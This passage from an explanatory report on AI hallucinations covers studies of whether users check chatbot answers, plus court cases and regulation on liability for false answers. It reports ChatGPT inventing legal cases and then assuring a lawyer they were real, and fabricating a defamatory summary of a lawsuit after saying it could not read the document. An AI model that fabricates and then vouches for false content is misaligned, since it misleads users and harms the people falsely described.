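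More important, counting clicks doesn't measure how often people check. A person may open a source because the subject interests her, and never look for the sentence that supports the summary. She may also check without clicking, by running a second search, going straight to a site she trusts or asking a pharmacist. The search and the site visit would fall in the last row of the table, and the conversation with the pharmacist would not appear in the browsing records. The share of answers that people check could therefore be well above 1%, or below it.

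Not clicking is often reasonable as well. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who had opened a link rejected wrong answers 37% of the time, compared with 19.5% for people who had no links. Suppose opening a source helps that much with a product that makes a major error in 5% of its answers, roughly the rate OpenAI reported for GPT-5-thinking. A user would then avoid one error for about every 114 answers she checked:

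errors avoided per answer checked = 0.05 × (0.37 − 0.195) ≈ 0.009

At a minute per check, that is nearly two hours of reading for each error avoided, which is well worth it for questions about eviction deadlines but not for questions about an actor's age. The estimate is rough and probably overstates the benefit of checking, because the people who chose to open links may have been more careful anyway. A low click rate would be alarming if it also held for searches about drug doses and legal deadlines, but Pew's figures don't separate those from searches about actors.

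### Doubting an answer without checking it

In October 2026, the economic consulting firm Analysis Group (2026) announced *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a paper on how consumers respond to hallucinated advice. The paper reviews other people's studies and contains no new consumer survey. Its main contribution is to distinguish three things that researchers often treat as one: skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision).

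A person can stop at any of these points. The tenant might doubt the thirty-day deadline but not look it up, or look it up and land on a page about another state's law. Nearly half of Americans who have seen AI summaries express little or no trust in them, yet hardly anyone opens the sources. These findings are consistent because people can doubt a summary without taking the time to check it.

Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies, mostly experiments. All 18 examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two skepticism, and none covered all three. When reliance falls, researchers often infer that people became more doubtful or checked more, without observing either. Studies of people using a real organisation's chatbot are rare, so there is still no good figure for how often customers of a bank or an airline check what its chatbot tells them.

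Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2026 study that logged the activity of 77 people as they used a chatbot to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers slipped plausible falsehoods into the chatbot's answers. People who relied on the chatbot too much tended to copy whole paragraphs, skip reading the task properly and keep going back to the chatbot. They also accepted false information after hesitating over it, so they seem to have doubted it without successfully checking it. Unlike Pew, these researchers knew which answers were false, but they had far fewer participants, and the tasks were not the participants' own.

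### Who checks least

Morning Consult's *Americans Can’t Look Away From AI Summaries* (2025) reports that one in ten American adults say they read only the summary and never scroll down to the full results. Young people, people with jobs and high earners were the most likely to say so, and they also use AI the most, which may explain much of the pattern. But use probably doesn't fully explain the result for high earners. Among people who had seen summaries, Pew found that 63% of those with upper incomes had at least some trust in them, compared with 50% of those with lower incomes.

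Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it, partly because it seemed magical to them. They also cite a study in which workers who were confident in AI reported less critical thinking, while those confident in their own ability reported more. These findings may not conflict with Morning Consult's, because a well-paid lawyer can know little about how chatbots work. None of this research measured checking directly, though, so any ranking of groups by how much they check would be a guess.

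Some people also have fewer ways to check an answer, and advice to confirm it with a doctor is of little use to those who can't afford one. Pew found in October 2025 that Americans without health insurance were more likely than others to get health information from chatbots. In KFF's March 2026 poll, 19% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider.

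### Whether checking has fallen

According to the accuracy paradox, people will check less as models improve. No published study appears to have followed the same users for long enough to test this. Pew's browsing records cover a single month, and the surveys either measured checking at only one point in time or measured something else.

Trends in trust don't show whether better models are lulling people into checking less. According to Bailiwick Express, people in the Melbourne and KPMG study trusted AI less and worried about it more than people in an earlier study from before ChatGPT, although use had grown. One would expect the opposite if better models were lulling people, but worries about AI also concern jobs and privacy. In Pew's October survey, 45% of people who often got health information from chatbots called it highly accurate, compared with 13% of less frequent users. Frequent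 use may increase trust, or people who already trust chatbots may use them more.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest experimental evidence. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a chatbot and could change their answers. The chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. The questions had two options each and were hard enough that a separate group of students got only 47% right.

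When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the accurate chatbot 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the accurate chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%. Reliance tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

This complicates the accuracy paradox. The invented example of models A and B depends on A's readers having learned to be wary from its many mistakes. But people may learn this only when somebody shows them the mistakes. If so, A's readers may be no warier than B's on subjects where feedback is rare, such as law or history, and a more accurate model would be safer there. The paradox is more plausible where feedback is quick. A programmer whose code keeps crashing soon learns to test it, and with a better model she would have fewer chances to learn this.

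Jones and colleagues told participants not to consult other sources, so their study measured reliance, not checking. Five conversations with a chatbot that is always right or always wrong are also a poor model of several years with one whose accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. A better study would record the same people's chats and browsing each year, grade the answers they received, and measure how often they checked the wrong ones. Finding enough people willing to share their conversations would be difficult.

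## Case reports and court rulings

Court files and medical case reports sometimes record details that browsing data can't, including the words a person read, whether she believed and checked them, and the consequences of the mistake. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a false answer can lead to a particular kind of harm, but cases alone can't show how often this happens. In two of the best-known cases, it isn't certain that a language model fabricated anything.

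### Lawyers who passed errors on

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that gives passengers two years to sue. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wanted federal decisions holding that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that two-year period. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took to be a kind of super search engine.

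According to the judge's sanctions order, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (Castel, 2023), Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy extended the deadline, and it gave a general answer that cited no cases. He then asked for supporting cases, specific holdings and more cases, and each time it described decisions that did not exist.

A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing in March 2023 because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca had known Schwartz for more than 25 years and read the document only for style. He did not look up any of the invented cases, so they reached the judge with his declaration under penalty of perjury.

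Schwartz searched for the main case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it because it didn't exist. He supposed that it might be unpublished or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, he attempted verification without skepticism. His assumption would have been sensible with a human assistant, who can hardly quote from a decision without having seen one.

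Avianca's lawyers reported two weeks later that they could not find most of the cases. When the judge demanded copies, Schwartz and LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". The fake decision begins with a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's claim that an airline denied him boarding on an overbooked flight. A second fake decision cites itself as a precedent. A careful reader could have noticed these problems, as well as the contradictory population figures that most people accepted in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

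Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case existed and was available in the major legal databases. (He gave the court two different accounts of what he made of that answer.)

In June 2023, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such rulings, records that he also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they acted in bad faith, mainly because they stood by the fake cases after others had questioned them. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the mistake promptly.

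The order deals with the lawyers' conduct. OpenAI was not a party, so the court had no reason to consider whether ChatGPT was a defective product. The harms Castel describes fell largely on people other than the lawyers, including the opponents who spent time and money exposing the fakes and a client who may have lost the chance to make real arguments.

### What the count of court cases measures

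Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, compiles the database. He includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and leaves out mere allegations. He also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that the person had used AI. The first count below comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and the last comes from Vaquill (2026), a legal software company.

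| Date | Cases in the database | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | – |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | about 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | about 5.0 |

The total tripled in less than ten months, but the database grew at a roughly steady five cases a day. This is evidence against the problem accelerating in 2026, although the dates show when Charlotin recorded the cases, not when the courts decided them. Of the cases in the October count, 1,492 were in the United States.

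Even an accurate count would mix three things:

recorded cases = filings prepared with AI × share containing invented material × share of those that a court identifies and Charlotin records

If lawyers prepared twice as many filings with AI and judges became 50% more likely to spot a fake, the count would triple even though each of those filings was no more likely to contain one. Both changes are plausible. Judges now know what to look for, and Charlotin has built software that checks references. The number of filings prepared with AI is unknown, so nobody can calculate the error rate from the count.

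The entries also differ a good deal. In one from April 2023, a Brazilian court fined a lawyer over a submission that included a fable co-written with ChatGPT, though the fable was not obviously a hallucination. In May 2023, before the *Mata* order, a court in Western Australia found that a man representing himself had cited fictitious authorities, and thought a program such as ChatGPT had perhaps helped him. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* notes that people send cases in, so the database can't be a definitive list. It also reports that some lawyers who submitted invented citations still won because they were right on the merits.

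Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders on the use of AI and ethics courses for lawyers. Courts are probably among the best places to catch such errors, since each side has a paid opponent with a motive to look up every citation. When a tenant asks a language model about an eviction deadline, no opponent checks the answer until it is too late.

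### A customer and an airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought a ticket that day and a return ticket five days later, then applied for the reduction. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

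In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link on the words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer. A member of British Columbia's small-claims tribunal rejected that argument, writing that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to double-check one part of its website against another. Pew's browsing records suggest that this is a realistic view of readers, most of whom would have no protection if the law expected them to open every link.

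Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for the chatbot's answers.

Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which required proof that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Moffatt's emails and prompt refund application made the reliance easy to believe.

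Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including $650.88 in damages. The damages should have been $670.88 by his own method. He replaced Moffatt's correct total for the two tickets, $1,640.36, with $1,630.36, and made another $10 error in calculating the cheaper outbound fare.

The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, though people often cite the case as one about AI hallucination. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using, and the wrong answer may have come from a script an employee wrote. The case is therefore poor evidence about language models. Rivers's reasoning does not depend on the kind of chatbot, since it applies equally to an ordinary web page.

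The Air Canada ruling is a fairly weak precedent. Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, and Air Canada relied on contract terms without filing a copy of them, so another company with a well-drafted disclaimer might do better.

### People falsely described

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes how the journalist Frederick Riehl used ChatGPT in 2023 while researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but Riehl kept asking until it produced a summary. According to this summary, the lawsuit accused the group's treasurer, Mark Walters, of embezzlement.

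Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint in a lawsuit. ChatGPT correctly declined at first, because it could not read the document, but then invented a summary that accused Walters, a radio host, of wrongdoing. The actual lawsuit did not accuse him of anything. Riehl had a copy of the complaint and worked out within an hour and a half that the summary was false, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

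In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds.

The first concerned what a reasonable reader would believe. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it to describe actual facts. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could give fictional answers, he had seen OpenAI's repeated warnings, and ChatGPT had just told him that it could not open the document. Cason held that a reader in his position would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* adds that the standard allows the reader "time for reflection".

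The second ground was that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and he did not rebut an expert who testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it made things up. Cason rejected this argument because it would make a developer liable for every mistake no matter how much care it took, which is strict liability rather than negligence. Because Walters was a public figure on gun rights, he also had to meet a harder test, proving that OpenAI knew the statement was false or probably false, and he did not meet it.

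Third, he admitted under questioning that the answer had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI to correct it.

Walters's argument about the release resembles the argument for waiting in 2022. It failed because defamation liability in Georgia depends on how carefully a publisher acted. OpenAI's knowledge that ChatGPT gave wrong answers, which Sutskever later described frankly, was not enough to make it liable. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Goldman says he thinks the case was too weak to teach much. He points out that OpenAI more or less sets the industry's standard of care, so the company will usually meet it.

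A much stronger case comes from Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota. Google's AI Overviews showed a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. As cancellations mounted, the company tried and failed to correct the claims with Google's own tools, according to Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong?*. It sued Google in March 2025.

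According to the complaint, one customer raised the supposed lawsuit with the company on 5 March 2025. The chief executive told the customer that the claim was false, but the customer still cancelled a $150,000 contract. If that account is right, the customer trusted the false answer over the chief executive's direct correction, perhaps because a company accused of fraud would deny it whether or not it was true. The complaint also alleges that Google's summary cited numerous sources, none of which contained the accusation. Li and Aral found that links like these can still reassure readers.

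Wolf River claimed that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024, and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. No court has tested those figures. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case considerably stronger than earlier ones, since the company appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google took almost three months to move it to federal court after receiving the $24.7 million claim, and the deadline was 30 days. The ruling was procedural, and whether Google defamed the company remains undecided.

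### What a disclaimer is worth in court

In January 2026, Google applied a version of the Georgia reasoning to search, telling a federal judge in Illinois that the disclaimers on AI Overviews would keep ordinary users from believing that the summaries conveyed facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). This argument is hard to reconcile with the reason Google's executives gave for their caution in 2022, that people have to trust its answers, and with Pew's finding that about half of the people who had seen such summaries trusted them at least somewhat.

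Riehl does not represent those people well. He had the original document, knew the organisation, and had watched ChatGPT contradict itself, whereas a homeowner who types the name of a solar company into Google has none of these advantages.

Other judges have been reluctant to end such cases early. In September 2026, a federal judge in Illinois let part of James Keene's suit against Google go ahead, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges that AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women, at one point citing a Wikipedia article that did not say so. The television series *Black Bird* dramatised his efforts to get close to a suspected serial killer in prison, so Google's software may have mixed up the two men. Keene also alleges that false statements continued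 into September 2026, long after he had complained. Google will find it harder to claim it did not know about an error once the victim has reported it.

In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, who says that Google's Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge relied on ordinary defamation rules at this stage. Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately biased Bard against him, and his evidence includes the chatbot's own statements to that effect. The judge would not yet rule out that such software "can review and understand its own programming". A court that later hears evidence on this question should be very wary of such statements. Schwartz made a similar mistake when he asked ChatGPT whether the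 cases it had given him were real.

Google could still win despite these rulings. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case generally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and Walters got past that stage before he lost, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* records.

A court in Munich went further and held Google liable for false statements in an AI Overview. In early 2026, people who searched for either of two local publishers together with the word "scam" got an AI Overview that falsely linked the companies to fraud and included a section on the features of the supposed scheme. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* explains that the court treated the summary as an independent answer because Google's software had combined material from several pages into a structure that none of them contained. Google therefore could not claim that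 it had merely listed other people's statements. The ruling is a temporary injunction (UTS, 2026). *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reports that Google said in June it would appeal.

In these cases, a disclaimer can be evidence that a reader would not have taken the answer as fact, or evidence that the company behaved carefully. The first use depends on how readers respond to disclaimers, and in experiments general notices hardly changed what people believed. A court may reasonably find that one forewarned journalist doubted an answer, but it would be a mistake to presume the same of everyone who scrolled past the small print. The second use is more defensible, though a company that knows its warning has little effect should not get much credit for printing it.

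### A patient who ate the wrong salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, is the clearest report of bodily harm in a medical journal. It describes a 60-year-old man who came to an American emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He was very thirsty but suspicious of the water the staff offered him. Within a day he was seeing and hearing things that were not there, and he tried to leave. The hospital detained him for psychiatric care.

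As the patient improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause psychosis. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

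The diagnosis is firm because a laboratory measured the bromide, but ChatGPT's role in the case is much less certain. The doctors never saw the conversation and had only the man's account, given while he was recovering from a psychosis. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

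That makes his account believable but does not confirm it. The answer he read may have been true, since bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, and the doctors thought the answer probably referred to a use like that. If so, he took the dangerous step himself when he drew a false conclusion about food from a true statement about chemistry. The answer would count as correct on a benchmark, but a pharmacist would have asked what the bromide was for.

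A case report can establish that injury from a chatbot's advice is possible, but it has no comparison group. It leaves out people whom a chatbot talked out of a dangerous diet, and people who poisoned themselves on advice from a website or a friend.

### Regulators and product safety

In a lawsuit over one false answer, the court examines how that answer affected one reader. Consumer protection agencies can investigate whether a company sells a product that predictably misleads people, even before any victim has noticed an error.

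In July 2023, The Washington Post published a 20-page demand that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sent to OpenAI. The FTC asked about complaints that the company's products had made false, misleading or disparaging statements about people, and what OpenAI had done to reduce such statements. It also asked for any research on how well consumers understood the accuracy of the answers. The last request was a good one, because the GPT-4 system card had no figures on how often users noticed mistakes.

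American law gives the agency two main tests. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The unfairness test fits undetected errors fairly well, because a person can't avoid an error she has no means of recognising, although a company would answer that she could have looked it up.

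In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. False answers could fall under the first two categories, but the published accounts did not mention them explicitly, unlike those from 2023. OpenAI's own safety documents show a similar shift away from the topic. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The company has said that the inquiry could change how it designs its models.

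On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, four months after Florida did. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* in Tech Policy Press, the attorneys general allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. For example, they allege that it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and failed to discourage suicide and violence.

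OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. This addresses the complaint about children better than the one about medicine, since protections for teenagers would not have helped a 60-year-old buying sodium bromide. The states have not yet proved any of their allegations. It also matters which advice they rely on, since an answer can be dangerous if it is false or if it leaves out a warning, as the one about bromide did.

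### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive would avoid the problem Walters faced, because a person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive was adopted in 2024, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 version written with physical goods in mind and expressly covers software. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, mention AI systems.

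The same recitals state that "information is not, however, to be considered a product". The content of digital files, such as e-books, therefore falls outside the rules. A chatbot is software, but its answers are information, so lawyers can read the directive as either covering those answers or excluding them.

On the narrow reading, a false answer is like a false sentence in a book. The EU's Court of Justice took this approach in a 2021 case about the Austrian newspaper *Krone*. Its health column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper.

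On the broad reading, the defect lies in the software that produced the answer. Suppose an app for diabetics displays the wrong blood sugar level. The number is information, but hardly anyone would doubt that the app was defective. *Krone* printed a column written by a person, whereas a chatbot's software generates the answer. The court was also interpreting the old directive, which did not expressly cover software.

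The broad reading seems better for answers that a model invents. It is less convincing when a chatbot accurately repeats a false statement from a web page it has found, because the software then acts more like an e-book reader. Many real answers contain both invented and repeated statements.

Even after winning that argument, the injured person must still show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A company could argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfect accuracy from a general chatbot that warns of mistakes. The directive weakens this defence, because its recitals say that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and it bars companies from excluding their liability by contract. Manufacturers may also escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge available at the time, but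 OpenAI could hardly claim this for hallucination, which it listed first among ChatGPT's limitations on the day the chatbot launched.

Evidence should also be easier to get. A court can order a company to disclose relevant documents once the claim is plausible. It can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In a case like the bromide poisoning, disclosure might produce the conversation the doctors never saw, if the company still had it.

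The types of harm the directive covers are a bigger limit. Individuals can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not for purely financial losses or damage to reputation. The directive would not cover Moffatt's air fare, Wolf River's contracts, the accusation against Walters or most of what a tenant loses by missing a deadline. Of the cases described here, only the poisoned patient's involves a kind of injury it covers.

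The directive takes effect through national laws. Germany's justice ministry, for example, included software in the draft law it published in September 2025. But member states may make their rules stricter or more lenient than the directive only where it allows them to, so they can't settle the question about information on their own. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide it. The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still govern older ones. Developers replace their models every few months, though, so the new rules will soon cover most of the chatbots people use.
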